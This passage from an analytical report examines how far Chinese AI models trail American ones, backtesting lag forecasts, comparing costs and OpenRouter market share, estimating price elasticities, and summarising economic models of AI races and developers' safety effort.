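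People who call the lag stable can mean different things:

- the lag stays the same, for example at six months
- the lag changes at a steady rate, for example by two months a year
- the lag varies around a level or a trend, but past errors show by how much

A forecast needs a known spread before it can have a margin of error. A steady level and a steady rate also lead to different forecasts. Suppose the frontier's score rises a points a year and the follower's rises b. In one month the follower gains b/12 points, which took the frontier b/a months. The follower therefore moves b/a months along the frontier's past while the calendar moves one month, so:

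growth of the lag = 1 − b/a months per month

With a = 15 and b = 13, the lag grows by 1.6 months a year. A six-month lag becomes 7.6 months after one year and 9.2 after two. The lag stays constant only if b equals a, and it shrinks if b is larger. Raising b by one point a year slows the growth by 0.8 months a year, so a forecast needs precise estimates of both rates.

### China's lag since 2024

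Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 put models from 2023 onwards on one scale. Sixteen Chinese models each set a new national record between May 2024 and July 2026, but only eight shortened the look-back lag, because the other eight did not pass another American record.

| Chinese model | Release | Lag just before | Lag just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 18.2 months | 3.0 months |
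| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

The fall in the lag in September 2024 came from a small gain in score. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 3.7 points more than the previous Chinese record, but that was enough to pass more than a year of American releases, because the American record had risen by just 2.6 points in the 14 months after GPT-4. Qwen2.5-72B may not have passed GPT-4 at all, since its 90% interval runs from 122.9 to 130.7 and GPT-4 scored 126.2.

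On the first day of each month from October 2024 to September 2026, the lag ranged from 1.5 to 8.5 months and averaged 5.2. The low points were higher in 2026 than before, which suggests that the lag has widened somewhat since early 2025.

### Trends that depend on the starting date

A straight line through the monthly readings can slope either way, depending on where it starts:

| First reading | Change in the lag up to September 2026 |
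|---|---|
| June 2024 | Shrinks by 2.3 months a year |
| October 2024 | Grows by 1.8 months a year |
| August 2025 | Grows by 0.7 months a year |
| December 2025 | Shrinks by 3.0 months a year |

Lines fitted to the scores have the same weakness. The American and Chinese trend lines described earlier imply that the lag grows by about three months a year. But the American line starts in September 2024, and the Chinese line starts four months later, with DeepSeek-R1. Starting both in September 2024 adds Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 to the Chinese line and raises its slope from 10.7 to 13.0 points a year, which reduces the implied growth of the lag to about one month a year.

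The longer line is the fairer comparison, because R1 scored almost four points above it, and a line that starts with R1 will be too flat. Even so, the longer line's rough 95% interval runs from a lag that shrinks by one month a year to one that grows by three months a year. The true interval is wider, since this calculation treats each model's score as exact. A chart with uncertainty bands also can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking if the bands are wide enough to fit both a converging and a diverging pair of lines.

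### A six-month backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting rule to past data and compares its forecasts with what happened. The test here makes a forecast on the first day of each month from April 2025 to March 2026, and each forecast is for the lag six months later. The three rules use only readings from October 2024 up to the day of the forecast:

| Rule | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
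| The lag stays at its last value | 1.8 months | 2.3 months |
| The lag returns to its average so far | 2.2 months | 4.5 months |
| The lag follows its trend so far | 2.4 months | 4.5 months |

Using the last value as the forecast worked best, but the errors followed a pattern. The first seven forecasts were too low by 2.1 to 2.3 months, and the other five were too high by 0.9 to 1.9 months. The trend forecast did badly because it extended recent changes in the lag. In April 2025, soon after R1's release, it predicted a lag of one month for October, but the actual lag was 5.5 months. In March 2026 it predicted 8.5 months for September, but the actual lag was 5.9 months.

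Always predicting a lag of six months would have produced an average error of only 0.9 months, which suggests that the lag was fairly steady during these months. But the average lag known in April 2025 was 3.5 months, so nobody could have arrived at six months from the record.

The last-value rule also gives six forecasts a year ahead, from April to September 2025, with an average error of 1.4 months. Forecasts should not be more accurate over a longer period, so the smaller error is probably luck.

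The backtest is also easier than real forecasting because it uses scores that Epoch AI calculated in September 2026, and earlier forecasters would have had different ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025 and 146.5 in the September data. That 1.9-point revision is larger than the rise in the Chinese record between July and December 2025, which was 1.7 points in the September data.

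### What so few releases do to the margin of error

The twelve forecasts overlap, so they amount to fewer than twelve independent tests. The 17 months from April 2025 to September 2026 contain fewer than three separate six-month periods, and a single release such as Kimi K2.5 affects several forecasts at once. Counting open-weight models instead of Chinese ones doesn't help, because the two groups set about the same number of records.

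If past and future errors come from the same distribution, the chance that the next error is no larger than the largest of n independent past errors is n/(n + 1). With two past errors, that chance is 67%. Reaching 95% requires 19 errors, which would take nine and a half years of non-overlapping six-month forecasts. An evaluator can get a narrower interval sooner by assuming a shape for the error distribution, but the record is too short to check that assumption.

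The distribution may not stay the same either. Epoch AI's trend line for American models without reasoning was at about 134 in mid-December 2024, and the upper end of its 90% interval for a new record was 139. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 142.7 that month. A forecaster relying on the older trend would have underestimated the frontier, regardless of what they predicted for China.

### Why older estimates don't form a series

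Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at about a year in 2024. Its later headline estimates were about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Taken together, these figures fall steeply and then rise slightly, but the 2024 study predates the ECI. In early 2025, Epoch AI reported the gap in percentage points instead. OpenAI's o1 led Microsoft's downloadable Phi-4 by 20 points on the GPQA Diamond benchmark and by 29 on MATH Level 5.

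Some of the fall in the lag was probably real. Under the look-back rule, the September 2026 data put open-weight models 15.6 months behind on 1 July 2024 and 4.4 months behind on 1 November. The rise is less convincing, because Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates and the gap in points was similar in both, at about 7 and 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which changes faster than the lag and is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. At that pace the gap would have closed in August, but China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still reported about 3% in October. In late November the top Chinese model scored 28% lower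 than the top American one on the Artificial Analysis index. A reader who followed the headlines would have seen the gap narrow quickly and then widen sharply, but none of these figures gives the lag in months.

### Published forecasts and what happened

The most precise forecast is in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). In June 2026, Dborin, a software company founder, fitted a line to the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026, though Dborin himself doubted the forecast.

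The forecast failed. Six days before that date, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* still reported an 18-point gap on the index, which is far too large to attribute to the index's revised tests.

Dborin also repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Open models went from 15 months behind to one or two on coding, while the lag grew moderately on most other tests. The flat average was a much better guide than the headline index, which apparently gave coding a large influence. The early part of a trend on that index is especially uncertain because, as yaroslavvb notes, models from 2023 score so low on its current tests that their order is noisy.

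Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect the lag to grow and shrink in cycles (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). A closed developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up. They divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, with different benchmarks for each, and conclude that open models match the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era. DeepSeek's updated R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

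Another halving would cut the next catch-up time to about two and a half months, but three eras are too few to establish a pattern, and the result depends on which model is chosen as the start of each era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the analysts' own agentic tests, and open models took six months to match it. Counted from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by 29% instead of roughly half. The idea of cycles is more persuasive than the halving. It fits the jump that o1 made in 2024, and it implies that a new approach could lengthen the lag just when the lag would disappear if the trend continued.

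DeepSeek was describing the present when it said that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months, but readers could take the statement as a forecast for Chinese models generally. That forecast was mostly right, since China's lag was within the range on the first of May, June, August and September 2026, and slightly above it, at 6.6 months, on the first of July. The range was too low for V4 Pro itself, which scored 149.2 on the ECI. GPT-5 was the first American model to reach that score, 8.5 months before V4 Pro's release.

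AISI put open models' lag in cyber at four to seven months, but warned that this figure did not predict whether they would match the jumps of April 2026. Anyone who used it as a forecast anyway would have expected an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits but not on Epoch AI's broader cyber index, so AISI's warning was sound.

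Some forecasts assume that a new American model will stay ahead for as long as the look-back lag. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated that China was six and a half months behind and predicted that Chinese models would match the best American models of the time about six months later. But the same article predicted that China would match Mythos Preview "within months", when that model was already about eight months old, so at least one American model had stayed ahead for longer than six months.

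In November 2026, Tom's Hardware suggested a nine-month lag, but that figure can't be scored because the article gave neither a date nor a measure. In December, ChinaTalk still estimated the lag at six to seven months.

### Six months ahead

A forecast of the look-back lag can use one fact that simple rules ignore. For every score up to the current American record, the date on which an American model first reached it is already known. On 1 September 2026, a forecaster could therefore list the possible lags for 1 March 2027:

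| Best Chinese score on 1 March 2027 | First American model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 157.3 (no progress since Kimi K3) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 11.9 months |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10.2 months |
| 162 | Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 months |
| Above 162.5 | One missing from the September data | 6 months or less |

The Chinese line that starts with R1 reaches 160.9 on that date, which would mean a lag of 10.2 months. The line that starts in September 2024 reaches 163.3, which would mean a lag of six months or less. This 2.4-point difference in the forecast score changes the lag by more than four months.

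A reasonable forecast in September would have put the lag at about six months, with a range from three and a half to ten. The lower end comes from the largest error of the last-value rule, and the upper end from the flatter Chinese line. The range should extend further above the forecast than below it because a pause in Chinese releases can add up to six months to the lag in half a year, while any fall in the lag depends on how many American records the next Chinese model passes. New limits on chips or distillation would justify a forecast closer to the upper end.

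The record supports little more than the forecast that Chinese models will probably still trail a year or more from now. None of these data are precise enough to forecast the lag in 2028 to the nearest month.

### The cost gap

Nobody has published a series of cost comparisons long enough for a similar backtest. CAISI has made two, using different models and tests. A forecast based on the first would have been wrong about which country was cheaper in the second.

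The cost gap also varies more between comparisons than it could plausibly change in six months. In two July 2026 comparisons, AISI found that open-weight models cost 60% and 98% less than closed ones. The same month, Tunguz, a venture investor, calculated that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, at list prices and with nine input tokens for every output token. A forecast therefore has to specify the models and the kind of work, or almost any outcome could confirm it.

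If American costs for a fixed ability fall by a factor of k_A each year and Chinese costs fall by a factor of k_C, a cost ratio of R becomes:

ratio after one year = R × k_C / k_A

The cost gap stays steady only if both sides cut costs at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate these rates for all models and for open-weight models, which can only roughly stand in for the two countries. A Chinese cost advantage of 2.5 times would shrink to 2.2 times after a year at their rates for GPQA Diamond, and would disappear at their rates for the mathematics test OTIS-AIME.

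Large cost advantages are safer to forecast than small ones. If American costs fell 13-fold a year and Chinese prices stayed fixed, V4 Pro's 45-fold advantage in AISI's hacking tasks would still be about 12-fold after six months, while GLM-5.2's 2.5-fold advantage would have become a disadvantage. But DeepSeek could remove much of V4 Pro's advantage in a day by reducing its discount on cached input.

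## Whether cheaper models take business from frontier developers

A cost gap can squeeze frontier developers' budgets, including their safety budgets, only if buyers switch to cheaper models or the developers cut prices to keep customers. Many buyers have switched since early 2026, at least for part of their work. But the list prices of the strongest models have hardly changed, and Anthropic's revenue has grown many times over.

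### Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter

Most of the evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure is from the House committees' November report, as summarised in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026).

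Open-weight models had gained share before and then lost it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that these models' share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They write in the introduction that the share stayed below 30%, which doesn't match their chart. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model. An American developer can evidently win this business back with a low enough price.

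Figures for 2026 vary because they measure different things. CNBC data in AI Central's *The Undercut* show Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens peaking at 46% in June, while Bloomberg data in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) put it at about 60% in July. Tunguz gives open-weight models 69% of tokens, but counts only models named in the data. Both sources on American companies put the Chinese share below 10% a year earlier, so it clearly rose, though the exact increase is uncertain.

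OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it handles just under 1% of the work that language models do. Its customers are mainly app developers and start-ups, and it makes switching between models easy. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) points out that OpenRouter's data leave out people who use a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, who probably include more established companies, seem to switch less. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of them used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and that most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work.

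OpenRouter's data also leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, and the House report warns that it could "drastically understate" use of these models. The hosting company Fireworks processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, which Cloutier and colleagues say was twice the volume of OpenAI's API in late March. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products, according to a July letter from the investor cited in the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

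### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House committees also gathered documents and held briefings with three American companies that use Chinese models. All three said they choose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb built a customer service agent with Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". DoorDash said it treats open-weight models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks that nobody has altered the model files. These precautions take staff time, which token prices don't include.

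Anysphere, the developer of the programming tool Cursor, built a competing model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It said Composer 2 performed comparably to top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost. But Cursor now plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to the House report quoted in Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Its new owner, SpaceX, also has its own Grok models to promote. Other companies may follow if the Trump administration makes them disclose their use of Chinese models, which it is considering, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

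These cases explain why companies adopt open-weight models, but not how much revenue frontier developers lose. In two more direct examples from AI Central, the automation company Lindy moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, and Coinbase halved its AI spending by running 1,200 agents on Chinese models.

### How buyers respond to prices

Economists measure how demand responds to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −1, a small price cut leaves revenue unchanged. If demand responds less than that, cutting the price reduces revenue.

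| Study | Prices compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | The same open-weight model at different hosts | −1.11 |
| Lisk | Groups of models from the same developer | −0.78 |
| *State of AI* | Different models | −0.05 to −0.07 |

Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations of hosts selling open-weight models. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day, so differences in model quality could not affect the result. Part of the response to price may come from OpenRouter's software, which factors in price when it picks a host. The estimate also covers only switching between hosts of the same model, which is much easier than switching from Claude to DeepSeek.

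*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, is more relevant to that larger move. Lisk used weekly data on 53 models from August 2025 to February 2026 and sorted each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products. The statistical model allowed for easier switching within the open-weight group or the closed group than between the two. If one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3%, but use of a product in the other group rises by only 0.08%.

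This suggests that cheap open-weight models compete mainly with each other, but the result may already be out of date. Chinese models had only just passed 30% of American companies' tokens when the data ended. Individual models' prices also barely changed during this period, so the study can't show what happens when a much better cheap model arrives. The elasticity of −0.78 depends on how much demand Lisk assumes is outside the platform, and becomes −1.10 under another plausible assumption, but the contrast between the two groups hardly changes.

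*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found almost no relation between a model's price and its use. Buyers may still care about price, because better models usually cost more and their quality attracts buyers whom the price would otherwise put off.

A temporary sale comes closer to an experiment. OpenAI heavily discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026, and kept a third, Sol, at list price. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra, 13.8-fold for Luna and 1.1-fold for Sol. With that increase in use, OpenAI's revenue from Terra on OpenRouter would have risen unless the discount exceeded 82%. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers.

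The models were new, so their use would probably have grown without the sale. Average daily use was even higher after the sale ended, but OpenRouter attributes this mostly to a few very large customers. Even so, the jump is too big to dismiss. Many buyers will switch models for a large discount, even if they barely react to a small one.

### When a model 30 times cheaper still loses

American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones, according to the House report. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per task and a frontier model costs $3.00, and each failure costs the buyer F dollars in repairs or lost business. A model that succeeds with probability p then has an expected cost of:

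cost per task = price + (1 − p) × F

The cheap model loses if its success rate is lower by more than 2.90 / F. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, which tests long computer tasks, gives realistic success rates. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open-weight model 67.9%, as Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, reports. If the frontier model succeeds 83.4% of the time:

| Cost of a failure | The cheap model loses if its success rate is below |
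|---|---|
| $5 | 25.4% |
| $20 | 68.9% |
| $100 | 80.5% |
| $1,000 | 83.1% |

A cheap model with a 67.9% success rate is the better choice only if a failure costs less than about $19. If a failure costs $1,000, the cheap model would have to be almost exactly as reliable as the frontier model to be the better choice.

The calculation changes if the buyer can catch failures before they do harm, for example with automatic software tests. The buyer can then try the cheap model first and send only the failed tasks to the frontier model. If the checks are free, this costs on average $0.10 + 32.1% × $3.00, or $1.06 per task, and completes at least as many tasks as the frontier model alone. The frontier developer keeps the hardest work but earns on average $0.96 per task instead of $3.00. Some companies already do something similar. An executive at the hosting company Vercel told CNBC that enterprise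 teams send each task to the cheapest model that is good enough for it.

### Whether frontier developers cut their prices

Weighted by usage, Demirer and colleagues found a price change in only 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5% for open-weight ones. A new closed model usually costs about the same as its predecessor. If strong cheap releases force prices down, cuts should follow soon after them:

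| Cheap release | What a frontier developer did next | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Google released the low-priced Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5 February | Google had offered an experimental version in December |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, and later Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price | No cut between versions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | OpenAI charged $5.00 per million input tokens for GPT-5.5 in July, against $0.14 for DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash | OpenAI had not matched the price |
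| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | OpenAI discounted Terra and Luna from 27 July | Possibly a response, but temporary and not for Sol |

The discounts that came 11 days after Kimi K3 are the most likely to have been a response to a cheaper model. But they could also have been an ordinary launch promotion, since GPT-5.6 had become publicly available only on 9 July, or an attempt to take customers from Anthropic and Google.

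A Mozilla report, as described by Business Standard (2026), makes the stronger claim that in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models cut prices sharply within a few months and forced the rest of the market to respond. The timing fits poorly with Demirer and colleagues' data, in which list prices fell most between mid-2023 and early 2024, before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024.

Falling costs make any such pair hard to interpret. If the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls fivefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest, a developer can halve its price after about five months without reducing its margin. American developers also undercut each other, and OpenAI's small models contributed heavily to the falls in Zhu's price index.

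The same index was flat from January to July 2026. Over roughly the same period, Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter tokens almost tripled to nearly 60%, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. The flat index is good evidence against a general price war in the first half of the year, though it is noisy and would miss private discounts.

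Buyers can also switch models for reasons other than price. AI Central reports that American companies' use of Chinese models surged during the 18 days in June when Anthropic's Fable 5 was suspended. The suspension can't explain the whole shift, because Chinese models had accounted for over 30% of those companies' tokens since February.

### Token share and revenue

Open-weight models can have most of the tokens and little of the revenue. If s is their share of tokens and closed models cost r times as much per token, then:

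open-weight share of revenue = s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

Nagle and Yue found that closed models had 80% of tokens and cost six times as much as open-weight models, which leaves open-weight models with 4% of revenue. In July 2026, Mozilla also reported 4% of revenue for open-weight models, but with "roughly a third" of usage. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for a 20% share of tokens, which is much more consistent with 4% of revenue. The revenue figure may therefore describe the market before the surge of 2026. With 60% of tokens, open-weight models would earn 20% of revenue if closed models cost six times as much, and 5% if they cost 30 times as much.

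Buyers pay very different prices for different kinds of work. In late 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation. Programmers used the most capable models on average. But customers don't always pay more for higher-stakes work, since legal work averaged only $0.16. *State of AI* reports that customers used Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Sonnet cost 13 times as much.

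Many of the tokens that go to cheap models would also not otherwise have gone to a frontier developer. A company that starts summarising every customer call because an open-weight model costs almost nothing to use, for example, raises the open-weight share of tokens without taking any revenue from Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues found that total use grew when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no clear loss for other models, but that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took customers almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

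Anthropic's sales show no sign of a collapse. Cloutier and colleagues put its annual recurring revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) above $65 billion in August 2026. They say it has added that much since May 2025, when its programming agent Claude Code became generally available. Its projected revenue for all of 2025 was $4.5 billion. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. They credit both Anthropic's products and abilities that benchmarks don't capture.

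Anthropic may be less exposed than its rivals because so much of its growth comes from programming, where buyers care most about capability. OpenAI's discounts suggest that competition is tougher among smaller models, whose buyers have more substitutes. Even Anthropic might have grown faster without competition from cheaper models. A developer that ordered chips expecting faster growth can come under financial pressure while its sales are still rising.

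## Models of how a rival's distance affects safety effort

A developer may fear losing customers to a rival, and may also fear that the rival will be the first to build an extremely powerful system. Economists and political scientists have modelled how this second fear affects safety. In the best-known model, a longer lead makes the leader safer. In later models, a longer lead doesn't have this effect under some conditions, and benchmark scores can't show which of those conditions hold.

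### Why a lead can buy safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Because safety costs speed, a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's payoff is:

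- 1 if its own project succeeds
- 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds
- 0 if there is a disaster

The number e, called enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts the leader if:

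s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can go up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut, so:

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

This matches the formula in the paper, which doesn't write out the inequality.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2. It gains nothing by doing so, because it can expect a payoff of 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) if it lets the leader win. With the same lead but e = 0.1, Δ/e is 2, so the leader can choose full safety, which removes the risk of disaster. The follower could win with safety just under 0.8, but it does better by letting the leader win, which gives it 0.9.

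Both teams would gain from an agreement to be fully safe. At e = 0.5, it would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could then get almost 0.8 by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it.

The lead in this model is not in months. A lead of 1 is just long enough to pay for full safety. If going from no safety to full safety delays a project by M months, a lead of L months is equal to Δ = L/M, and:

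leader's safety = L / (e × M), up to a maximum of 1

At e = 1, a six-month lead gives a safety level of 0.5 if full safety takes one year and 0.25 if it takes two years. The values of e and M for real developers are guesses.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

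| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know nothing, each has a 50% chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises that chance by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is s × e × x/µ. But the cut also lowers the expected payoff by x/2, because the team has a 50% chance of winning with a project that is less safe by x. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e).

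A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close, even if both teams are strong. This makes full information the most dangerous case in the first row. At lower enmity, full information can be safer than private information because even a modest lead makes the leader careful.

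Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The parameter m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the leader's safety again becomes Δ/e, which confirms the derivation above.

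Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because cutting corners is more likely to benefit the state that does it. In one example, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, full information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. When m is close to zero, neither state takes any risk, however close they are.

Published estimates of the lag bring a race closer to full information, which could raise or lower the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high for technologies that build on existing ones. Much of frontier AI does, though luck can still matter because some advances, such as reasoning models, are unexpected.

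A mistaken belief about a rival can also drive a race. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers use this case to illustrate their model, so it is weaker evidence for the model than a test on cases chosen in advance would be.

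### Followers that cut corners

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a follower far behind can't win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower can win from behind by deploying a technology before it is safe. Two states have knowledge levels from 1 to 3 and may move up a level in each period. At any time, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deployment is risk-free only at level 3. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

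The comparison is between a gap, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, and a tie, with both at level 2. In one example, a state at level 1 has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys. At level 2, it can deploy an equally capable version with a 1% chance.

A shorter lag can raise or lower the risk. If enmity is high and the level 1 version has a reasonable chance of winning, the follower deploys it without waiting, and the risk is greater when the follower trails than when the two are tied. If enmity is moderate or the level 1 version is weak, the follower waits, and the risk rises when it catches up.

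Making a technology safer can also backfire in this model. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most capable version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, both can hold back while one is ahead. A safety improvement that reduces the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would start using a version they had previously avoided.

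There is weak experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

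The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Participants made unsafe choices about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, those who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

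The opponent's last move was a better predictor of unsafe choices. In the full versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times higher after an unsafe move by the opponent. If developers behave similarly, seeing a rival cut corners may influence them more than the rival's distance does. The experiment is only a rough guide, because a player's unsafe moves could not cause a disaster for both sides.

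### When a leader gives up its lead

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is a firm's top speed. When the most capable model gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

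Both firms can either race at full speed or pace themselves to stay in line with safety knowledge. Which of these can last depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous racing is:

| Effective hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
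| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing |

A leader may give up its lead by slowing down until its rival catches up, because two firms that are level both have a reason to pace themselves. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, by contrast, a lead makes safety possible.

A leader's decision whether to slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader with a small lead gains by slowing down if its rival will pace itself after catching up. If the rival will keep racing, slowing down reduces the leader's payoff by 1.5%. A leader whose models are already far ahead of safety knowledge keeps racing in either case, because waiting would take too long.

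Unreleased models make pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, the firm can build a longer lead before they respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is between the two limits, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before deployment is short enough. A lag measured from public releases does not include the lead a firm builds before deployment.

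### When nobody can get ahead

Under the Δ/e formula, two equally capable teams that know each other's capability choose no safety. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a case in which having no lead makes developers more careful. Three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a common rule on research spending, they would take 69 months.

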